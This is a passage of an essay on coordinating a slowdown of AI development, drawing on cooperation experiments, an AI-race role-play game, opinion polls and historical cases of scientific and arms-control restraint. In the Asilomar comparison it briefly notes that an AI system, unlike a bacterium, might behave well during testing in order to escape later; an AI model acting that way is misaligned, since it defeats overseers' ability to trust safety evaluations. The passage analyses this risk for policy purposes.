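Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be is less harmful to cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg found in an earlier experiment, published in 2012, that it made no difference as long as players knew where the threshold was.

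AI developers are uncertain about the threshold itself, since nobody knows which capability is dangerous or whether the danger begins at any definite point. A company considering a slightly stronger model can reason, like a student in the 140–160 version, that the extra step probably won't be the fatal one. The company would also get all the profit while everyone shared the danger.

The formula also gives some reason for hope, because a larger loss makes cooperation possible over a wider range of possible thresholds. Executives who believe a mistake would kill them and their families have far more to lose than €15, so they might hold back even if the dangerous level could be almost anywhere, but they also give up far more than €1 by doing so. And the students agreed on the range and the odds, while Yudkowsky and Sacks do not agree that a threshold is near. In a related climate experiment,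 cooperation suffered most when the players did not know how likely each possible threshold was.

AI also differs from these games in that careful developers cannot make up for a careless one. In the games, if one student buys nothing, the other nine can save the group by buying more chips.

### Warnings and promises

Scientists might narrow the uncertainty as the danger approaches. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether a warning halfway through a version of Milinski's game would restore cooperation. The 240 participants played in groups of six, and each had $40. If a group missed the threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining money.

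Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of these groups received an unexpected message that narrowed the range. The table shows how much the groups paid in and how many would have been safe if the threshold was $120, the middle of every range.

| What the group knew | Average total paid | Groups that paid at least $120 |
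|---|---|---|
| Threshold is $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Warning: $84 to $156 | $109 | 40% |
| Warning: $108 to $132 | $124 | 70% |

The vague warning had no clear effect. The precise one significantly raised payments in the second half of the game, but with only ten groups in each condition, the difference in success rates could be due to chance. Even with the precise warning, only 20% of the groups paid the $132 ($22 per player) that would have made them completely safe. Tests for dangerous capabilities could give AI developers similar warnings, but they would have to locate the danger quite precisely to change what developers do.

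Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that a group of selfish players would have paid about $11 in total, but the groups that received no warning also paid much more than that. They paid $101, close to the $107 that would have been best for them jointly. At that level a group still had less than an even chance of escaping the danger, because full safety would have cost everyone all their money. So some of the apparent failure to cooperate was a reasonable response to a very uncertain danger, and the same could be true of AI. If safety might require giving up AI progress for fifty years, even developers who trusted one another completely might accept some risk.

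Promises can help too. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which the software made three players pay the maximum for the first three rounds while the other three paid nothing. The players who had paid nothing were now richer, but they went on paying much less than the poorer ones, and groups often failed. When players could announce how much they would give, the rich promised to make up the difference, the poor believed them, and groups succeeded much more often. The country leading in AI may need to make a similar promise to the country behind it.

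*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even when the groups were culturally mixed. Messages did not change the behaviour of committed free riders, but they kept cooperative players from giving up when the group fell behind. The study concludes that climate negotiators may achieve more by building on existing goodwill than by persuading sceptics, but this approach would suit AI poorly if a single sceptic could build the dangerous system.

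### An AI race played for money

Players in these games do not compete to win. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added competition in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in a technology race. Each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moved a company forward one step, while unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and earned more points immediately.

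The race lasted at least five rounds, after which every round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had made that choice, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the experiment.

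The first three payoff columns below come from the study's formulas, for players who make the same choice in every round. The last column shows how 338 people played from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 56% |

A player who is always safe against an unsafe rival gets only about 5 points. At a maximum risk of 10%, unsafe development therefore earns more points whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the players face an assurance game, at least if they never vary their choice. Two safe players would have earned 59 points each at a maximum risk of 90%, more than eight times as much as two unsafe players. Participants still chose unsafe development more than half the time, and raising the maximum risk from 60% to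 90% made no difference.

At the two higher risk levels, both players would have done best by holding back together, but they mostly did not. This is evidence against expecting fear alone to bring developers together.

Participants' taste for risk, measured before the race by a choice among six gambles ranging from safe to very risky, did not predict how they raced. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were roughly twice as high if the rival had just done so. Fernández Domingos and Han also conclude that players took more risks when they were behind, as the study's title says, but the evidence for this is weaker. In their main statistical analysis, the effect is significant in only one of the versions that include it, and only for rounds after both players had chosen safe development. They had not planned either analysis in advance, and they warn against reading the results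 as proof of cause and effect.

The players couldn't talk, sign an agreement or inspect each other, so the experiment shows what happens without any coordination. A setback hurt only the winner, so the experiment also leaves out the most important feature of an AI catastrophe, which is that one reckless developer could ruin its rivals as well as itself. Fernández Domingos and Han want future experiments to add monitoring, binding commitments and coordinated slowdowns, which would test a pause much more directly.

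In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same race with seven language models, in games of two to five players. Models that took risks equally often overall could react quite differently to a rival's move or to falling behind, and adding more competitors had no consistent effect. In comprehension checks, some models could reproduce the rules but made mistakes in tracking the score or calculating their expected payoffs. Changing the answer format could also change the models' choices. Such simulations are cheap, but so far they are not a good substitute for experiments with people.

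### Role-playing the race

Role-playing exercises include much of what the experiments leave out, such as treaties, spies and governments. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), three organisers of a game called Intelligence Rising look back on 43 sessions between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and a large technology company from each country. Each turn, the teams choose policies and research projects, and can keep either secret. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, its safety depends partly on a dice roll.

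A typical session had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 of the 43 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and in at least ten sessions they were the majority. Five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common.

These players raced even though they knew the dangers better than most people. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When one did, the organiser could privately ask each team whether it would comply or cheat, and indicated how easy cheating would be given the effort the teams had put into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. In one example, a company signs a treaty not to advance AI until the safety research is complete, then continues in secret.

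No team ever held back alone. In almost every game, the organiser explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to wait for safety reasons, and every team declined. Yet the companies had often spent earlier turns persuading both governments that AI safety was important.

When players did cooperate, it was usually because a government made them, by nationalising its AI companies or entering a partnership with them. The results were best when the governments also had an agreement with each other. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the Chinese team could take control of its companies or partner with them more easily than the American team, which had to overcome opposition in Congress and the courts. American elections also made cooperation harder. When the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the new president often broke with the previous president's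 strategy and other teams stopped relying on American promises, though this depended heavily on how the players chose to portray the president.

Players had the best prospects when they recognised the problem early, built trust over years and agreed on strict verification. Races often led to talks in the final turns, but these usually failed, and hasty deals could end in cyberattacks or war. Abraham and colleagues' repeated game suggests that a cheater has little retaliation to fear near the finish, which may be one reason. The organisers also came to believe that a good outcome often requires each side to guarantee the other's autonomy, so that neither government fears the other will use AI to impose its own system.

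There are good reasons not to treat these games as forecasts. The organisers designed the rules, refereed the games and drew the lessons, and they had written records of only 17 sessions. Players can win, and they lose nothing if humanity dies in the game, so the game may encourage recklessness. But many players cared more about AI safety than the average executive or general does, which should have made restraint easier. It is hard to know which effect is larger. Still, no team took the option to wait in any of the 43 games.

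### What people say they want

The largest survey to ask AI researchers about the speed of progress was run in 2023 by the research group AI Impacts. It asked 2,778 researchers what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, if any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. So researchers disagreed about whether slowing down was desirable, even when it would not make any project fall behind the others. The models that now worry people did not exist then, and opinions may have changed a lot since.

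The American public is much less divided. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* describes a survey of 1,509 US adults in July and August 2025. Respondents were told that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. In all, 67% were in favour, 36% of them strongly, while 16% were opposed and 17% were unsure.

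Other polls asked about speed in general. In a May 2026 Economist/YouGov poll, 71% of Americans said AI development was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* reports that majorities said the same in February. A memo from the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) cites a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down, and an August 2023 YouGov poll in which 72% of voters preferred slowing it. The questions and samples differed, so the lower Ipsos figure does not show that support has fallen.

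It is easy to agree that something is moving too fast, so polls are more useful when they mention a drawback of slowing down. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, which the Daily Beast reported in *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, while 23% preferred rapid advances. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to manage the risks. Two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, which is the argument Sacks relies on.

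Even the Fox News question does not cover whether voters would accept falling behind, so a voter could favour care while assuming that America will keep its lead. Verasight did not tell respondents whether China would pause too.

Voters may also be thinking of regulation more than a halt. In a June 2026 poll for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 78% chose mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced AI, while 14% chose no regulation. Voters also said companies should build the most powerful systems only if people can shut them down and keep them under control. Someone could hold all these views and still oppose keeping AI weak for decades. All these polls are American, so they cannot show whether people in China would support their country's side of a deal.

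### From opinions to choices

The threshold experiments show both what people promise and what they do, so they give some idea of how far such opinions might carry over into action. In Barrett and Dannenberg's widest range, only 18% of students bought as many chips as they had just pledged, even though a pledge to nine people who will see whether you keep it is a stronger commitment than an answer to a pollster. Almost all the students kept their word when the threshold was certain, so dishonesty alone doesn't explain the broken pledges. Support for a slowdown may be just as sincere and still collapse once restraint requires large sacrifices and nobody can say exactly what it prevents.

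But the experiments differ greatly from the real decision. Many of the players were students, they risked the price of a meal, and they had no company, career or country to protect. Larger stakes could push people in either direction, since the possible gains and losses would both be bigger. Negotiators also have tools that the players lacked, such as contracts, inspections and penalties for cheating. The experiments are better evidence about which conditions help, such as a clear threshold and trust in the other side's promises, than about how likely the United States and China are to succeed.

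The public also doesn't decide how fast AI companies move, though it can influence the decision through governments. In Intelligence Rising, AI became the decisive issue in an American presidential election in only a small number of games, near the end. Public Citizen's memo reports that 76% of voters would prefer a candidate who supports regulating AI because the risks are so large. That figure doesn't show how many would choose that candidate over one who promised lower prices or taxes, which would matter to a president weighing a costly pause.

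## Historical cases of restraint by scientists and industries

Scientists have sometimes given up work they badly wanted to do, even with their careers at stake. These cases show how experts behave under real competition, but they are hard to interpret because people abandon technologies for many reasons besides fear of the consequences.

### What counts as holding back

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which people had good reason to expect large gains from a technology but gave them up out of concern about harm to others. Inventions that people dropped because they did not work do not qualify. AI differs slightly from these cases, since developers who fear a catastrophe also have a selfish reason to stop.

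In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas describes many technologies that people delayed or abandoned, including radiological "death dust" weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. He has also compiled a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need investigation.

Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint has been, because abandoned projects leave little record. Weapons that states planned but never built are much less well known than those they built, and historians may assume that the unbuilt ones could never have worked. But people could also overestimate restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in America to a view of petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. Petrol cars also had a much longer range, so buyers may just have chosen the better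 machine. We also can't learn how often attempts at restraint fail from a list of technologies that people held back.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that slowing down a valuable technology is ordinary. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries barely pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of people, even though these might make them more competitive, and they reached this position without much explicit coordination. Grace also points out that nobody needs a world government to stop people eating sand, because hardly anyone wants to. Similarly, if developers were sure that superintelligence would kill them, they would not need a treaty to stop them from building it.

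Most of Grace's examples do not involve the problem Yudkowsky raises, in which one careless rival can defeat the purpose of everyone else's restraint. For example, a regulator that delays a vaccine protects trial volunteers in its own country even if another country goes ahead.

Maas is not very optimistic about AI either. Inventors found it easier to give up a technology when it needed many years of work with no profitable product along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. The polls suggest that the public may now dislike AI. But several companies are developing it, and they can sell each model on the way to superintelligence.

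### Fission secrecy, 1939–1940

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If the split released more neutrons, these could split other nuclei in a chain reaction and perhaps cause an enormous explosion. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject before Germany learned too much.

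Spencer Weart's history *Scientists with a secret* describes how close Szilard came to getting physicists to delay publication. He needed the agreement of a few laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark, and of the main journals. Prompt publication mattered a great deal to physicists' careers, so Szilard and his friends proposed that authors still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first. The journals would delay printing while cooperating laboratories shared the manuscripts. Everyone would know immediately if a group broke the agreement by publishing, but they might not notice if a manuscript reached Germany.

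Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first responded to the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!" He and Szilard both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the unlikely possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would work and taking precautions. Fermi eventually gave way to the majority. Leading British physicists promised to support secrecy, as did Niels Bohr, although he doubted that it could be maintained.

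Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to keep its fission research secret. Szilard had written to Joliot in February that a cable would follow if the Americans decided on secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. When a formal proposal reached them at the end of March, they rejected it. Joliot believed in open science, and the team thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees. A misleading American press release made it look as if the most important facts were already public.

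The attempt failed within weeks, largely for lack of trust. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

The physicists had more success a year later. War had ended open publication in Britain, France and Germany, but Americans went on publishing. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley reported a result that pointed towards plutonium, an easier route to a bomb, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee, which held back the sensitive ones and expected to publish them later with their original dates. By then German troops were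 defeating France. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, the arrangement was purely voluntary and was still nominally in effect in June 1945.

Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and Fermi reluctantly kept the result secret. German scientists measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on it and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

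But these physicists kept doing research after they stopped publishing it, and the Americans went on to build the bomb. The 1940 arrangement worked among people on the same side who wanted to stay ahead of an enemy. AI companies could use something like it to stop dangerous algorithms from spreading, but it is much less useful as a guide for rivals who would have to stop their work together.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

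Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often different species. They can insert it into a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that another scientist warned that a cancer-causing gene might escape and spread among people, and that Mertz dropped the experiment.

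Within two years other researchers had made the technique much simpler. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment until they understood the dangers better. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would combine DNA from animal viruses with DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

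The scientists who had to agree were mostly academic molecular biologists. They gave up particular experiments, and perhaps the credit for a discovery, but could continue with most of their work. No inspectors checked on them. A scientist who cheated would have had trouble publishing the results without revealing the violation, but could have used the time to get ahead. *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) says the moratorium was "universally observed", and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until February 1975, when some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided that most of the research could go ahead under strict precautions.

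### How the work resumed

Asilomar is the closest historical match to solving safety on weak systems first. The basic rule was that containment should be as strong as the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, proposed four levels:

| Estimated risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
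| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazard and expect very little | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms that are unlikely to be more harmful than the originals | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that releases droplets |
| Moderate | The result could cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, weakened organisms |
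| High | An escape could seriously threaten staff or the public | Air locks, showers, treated waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened organisms |

Some experiments remained off limits altogether, including those with genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

Scientists could do useful experiments in weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Berg and colleagues thought this could make the research safer by many orders of magnitude. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes how researchers modified K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to need nutrients that are scarce in nature and to be sensitive to sunlight and bile. Before anyone could rely on such a strain for extra safety, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had to approve data on how well it survived.

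The rules were strict at first, and officials relaxed them as evidence came in. Talbot and Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, give the main steps:

- In mid-1976 the NIH issued binding rules for the research it funded, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment.
- In June 1977 experts at a workshop agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a dangerous microbe.
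- In December 1978 the NIH lowered the required containment for experiments in general and exempted those with the least potential hazard.
- In January 1980 it relaxed the rules for many experiments with K-12, the strain that about 80% of studies used.
- In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 from the rules.
- In April 1982 it simplified the rules again but kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. An earlier proposal would have made them voluntary.

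The full process therefore took about eight years, although most scientists had to stop for only a few months, if at all.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The NIH could enforce its rules on academic biologists because they depended on public grants, but it had no such power over private companies. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Many companies chose to follow the rules, and by 1983, according to Talbot, 51 had registered their safety committees with the NIH. Frontier AI developers are also private companies, and no public funder can stop them by withholding a grant.

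Little money was at stake in 1974, but that soon changed. In November, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique. The two named inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had signed Berg's letter. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and several groups were soon racing to clone the gene for insulin.

In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat insulin genes using a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi writes that the researcher mistakenly thought it was approved. But the laboratory kept working with the clones for about a month after discovering the breach, and only later destroyed them. The university investigated because of rumours. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time reported that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

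The strictest rules on recombinant DNA covered natural DNA from higher organisms, because it might contain unknown virus genes. Genentech legally avoided them by having chemists build an insulin gene from scratch, which was probably safer as well as faster. AI developers could similarly use better algorithms to build more capable models while staying under a FLOP threshold, but those algorithms would not make the models any safer.

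Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work for later controversies, which he thought were often "beset with economic self-interest" and conflicts over values. At Asilomar, the scientists raised the alarm themselves and agreed on a plan before entrenched opposition could form, which is no longer possible in AI.

The scientists at Asilomar also kept their task narrow. At the opening session, the organiser David Baltimore excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of humans from the discussion, so the agreement did not test whether rival governments would give up a military advantage. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, regrets the absence of Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons.

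The most important difference between this case and AI may be the hazard itself. Biologists could check in small experiments whether a weakened strain survived outside its special conditions, then keep using that strain. A bacterium does not behave well during a test in order to escape later, as an AI system might. A strain that has lost its ability to live in the wild can also still make insulin, whereas the skills that make an AI system useful, such as planning and writing software, are often the same ones that make it dangerous. Weakening the system therefore removes much of its usefulness, and results from the weak version may not hold for a stronger one.

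The biologists were also lucky that the danger turned out to be very small. Berg wrote that hundreds of millions of experiments had caused no documented harm to public health. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can pause for a few months and then relax their precautions when the news is reassuring, but it did not test whether they would have held back for decades if the news had been bad.

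### Gain-of-function research

In gain-of-function research, scientists give an organism new abilities. The most disputed experiments make viruses more contagious or deadly to learn how a pandemic might start. Influenza researchers voluntarily paused some of this work in January 2012, after two teams had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The pause was meant to last 60 days but lasted about a year.

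In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the Obama administration stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Only the American government had to agree. The affected laboratories gave up grants, and officials could look for violations in grant proposals and published papers. Researchers with other funding, or in other countries, could legally continue, though the government asked those in the United States to stop as well. The National Institutes of Health let some of the affected projects resume during the pause.

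The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for proposals of this kind. The review did not settle the scientific dispute over whether the benefits justified the risks. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, two former members of the American government's biosecurity advisory board recall that well-meaning, informed people often could not agree because the questions were partly about values. A pause in AI that is supposed to last until the safety problems are solved could end the same way. If experts cannot agree on whether the problems are solved, officials may set up a committee and lift the pause.

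### Heritable genome editing

When scientists edit the genes of an embryo, the resulting person can pass the changes on to later generations. *Trust in Science* compares the early debate about embryo editing to Asilomar because scientists talked informally, published a call for a ban on certain uses, and then held a larger conference. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start pregnancies until the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed. Researchers could still edit embryos in the laboratory, so most of them gave up little.

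Any fertility clinic with the right skills could break this norm. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A journalist had just found the trial in a public register. Several American scientists had known about He's plans and some had objected privately, but none had alerted the public. The norm had lasted three years before this first known breach, which informal monitoring failed to prevent.

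The breach did not start a race. Scientists around the world condemned it, and a Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison. Grace mentions the case as the exception to a remarkably broad pattern of restraint. A norm like this can survive a violation because the direct harm falls on a few children and their descendants. Other scientists also gained no decisive advantage by following He, and risked prison if they tried. If a developer broke an agreement not to build superintelligence, there might be nobody left to punish it.

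### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are the most recent case, and in some ways the most similar to superintelligence. Many of the molecules of life are left- or right-handed, like gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes early enthusiasm for such organisms. Supporters hoped to use them in industry, where ordinary viruses could not infect them, and thought they would be safe because they would not interact with other life.

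In December 2024 a group of scientists argued in *Science* that this separation makes mirror bacteria dangerous. Immune systems might fail to recognise the bacteria and natural predators might be unable to eat them, so they could spread through people, animals and plants. Kate Adamala, the paper's lead author, had worked towards a mirror cell herself but gave it up.

The scientists want nobody to create mirror life unless new evidence dispels these concerns. That requires restraint from every laboratory that might become able to do it, and from their funders. Laboratories and funders would give up little now. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on symposia in Japan, gives an estimate that mirror life could be 10 to 30 years away, so no company would have to withdraw a product. Agreeing is easier while the prize is distant, as in Abraham and colleagues' repeated game.

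Support has grown since then. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*, a paper on detecting mirror organisms, reports that the British government's chief scientific adviser chaired an expert meeting on the subject in January 2025 and that Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the recommendations that September. Scientists also discussed the risks at conferences in Paris and Manchester. But nobody has yet come close enough to creating a mirror organism to be strongly tempted to do it.

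Researchers could still create a mirror bacterium gradually. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* notes that they have already made mirror proteins and pieces of mirror DNA, and are working on mirror enzymes. Mirror molecules have legitimate uses and cannot reproduce by themselves, but each advance brings a complete mirror cell closer. A secret project could look like ordinary chemistry until it was well advanced, and it might be too late to respond once a mirror bacterium had escaped.

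Experts at the British meeting noted that many of the risks would remain unclear unless someone created mirror life. Scientists can test individual mirror molecules and study how immune systems respond to them, but they cannot check how a complete mirror bacterium behaves without making one. The staged approach that worked for recombinant DNA may therefore not settle the most important question. For now, the scientists favor stopping well before anyone makes a mirror bacterium.

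## Historical cases of restraint between states

A government that restrains itself takes a bigger risk than a laboratory that does the same, because a rival that cheats may use what it builds in a war. Governments have still signed arms control agreements with countries they expected to fight, but not often. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this rarity puzzling, since the world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces in 2016 and rivals who cut back together could keep the same balance of power for less money.

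### The offer to give up the atomic bomb

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the offer to a panel that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The panel thought inspections alone could not stop governments from making bombs in secret. It wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb, while countries kept their own power stations. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented a tougher version that added punishments for violators, which no country could veto in the Security Council.

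Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. They would consider how to check on one another only after that, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. On 30 December ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council, so the plan was effectively dead. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

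Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had more than enough problems to make it fail. One was the order of its steps. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs until a late stage. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, objected that this asked the Soviets to reveal their only two cards, their scientific progress and their uranium reserves, before the Americans decided whether to play. Gromyko's proposal would have disarmed the United States before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union. The country ahead in AI would face a similar difficulty if it had to stop before inspectors could see what its rival was doing.

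Neither government was eager for a deal. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which Stalin approved a public call for permanent international inspections, but Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the Soviet bomb. In Washington, many officials believed the Soviet Union lacked the industry and uranium to catch up soon. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared the Soviet Union to an oxcart and the United States to an automobile. Officials who are equally sure of their lead in AI will see little reason to give it up for an agreement.

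### Why inspections are hard to accept

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the inspections that could show a country is not cheating also reveal other things to its rival, such as where to aim bombs or how weak the country's army is. The more common explanation is that countries fear secret cheating.

In their model, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. If future payoffs count as much as present ones, the first state keeps the agreement when

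[p + d × (1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

where p is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, d the chance that the rival detects a programme that has not yet succeeded, S the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance, G what the state gains by arming successfully instead of getting caught, and k the cost of the programme. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If p is 10%, the rival needs at least a 22% chance of detection. If a faster programme raises p to 20% and nothing else changes, the rival needs 62.5%.

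An agreement therefore needs a minimum level of monitoring, but there is also a maximum, beyond which the rival learns so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only cheating, rivals could always reach an agreement, even where a secret programme would be fast and decisive, because a rival that noticed the programme immediately would be no worse off than without an agreement. Gan's model includes the cost of monitoring but not the secrets it reveals, so an AI agreement could run into either limit.

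Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but could not prove it. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work. But Saddam also lived in them, the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspections as a sign that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A government that had stopped developing advanced AI could look just as guilty if it kept inspectors out of data centres that its spies or armed forces also used.

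### Limits on what rivals can count

Rivals can avoid this problem by limiting things they can see from outside. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 capped battleships at a total of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It provided for no inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers would reveal a violation long before the ship was ready.

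The great powers also discussed limits on armies and aircraft but never agreed on any. Factories could switch from making airliners to making bombers, and only inspections could confirm that they had not. Allied inspectors had managed such checks in defeated Germany, but Britain refused to let foreigners inspect its own forces. Its military stocks were very low, and ministers feared that France would lose faith in British protection if anyone saw the "bareness of the cupboard".

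The Washington naval treaty held back battleship building for more than a decade. But navies put money into large cruisers, which it hardly restricted, until a second treaty limited those too in 1930. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in December 1934, and the Washington limits ended two years later. Battleships were slow to build, so the other countries had time to respond. An AI developer that left an agreement could resume training almost at once if it had kept its chips.

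Spy satellites later made missile silos as easy to count as battleships. Coe and Vaynman think this is why the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded in 1972. The 1972 agreements, known as SALT I, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years and limited defences against missiles. They did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, so both countries added more, much as AI developers could get round a FLOP threshold with better algorithms. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) shows that the Nixon administration had several aims in the missile-defence treaty, including a more stable balance and an advantage over the Soviet Union, so rivals can sign the same agreement for different reasons.

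Satellites could not keep track of smaller missiles on mobile launchers. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. Negotiators found a narrower method, in which inspectors would watch one production site with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had meanwhile concluded that its generals were using secrecy mainly to hide incompetence. In 1987 the two countries signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating.

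### Stopping nuclear tests

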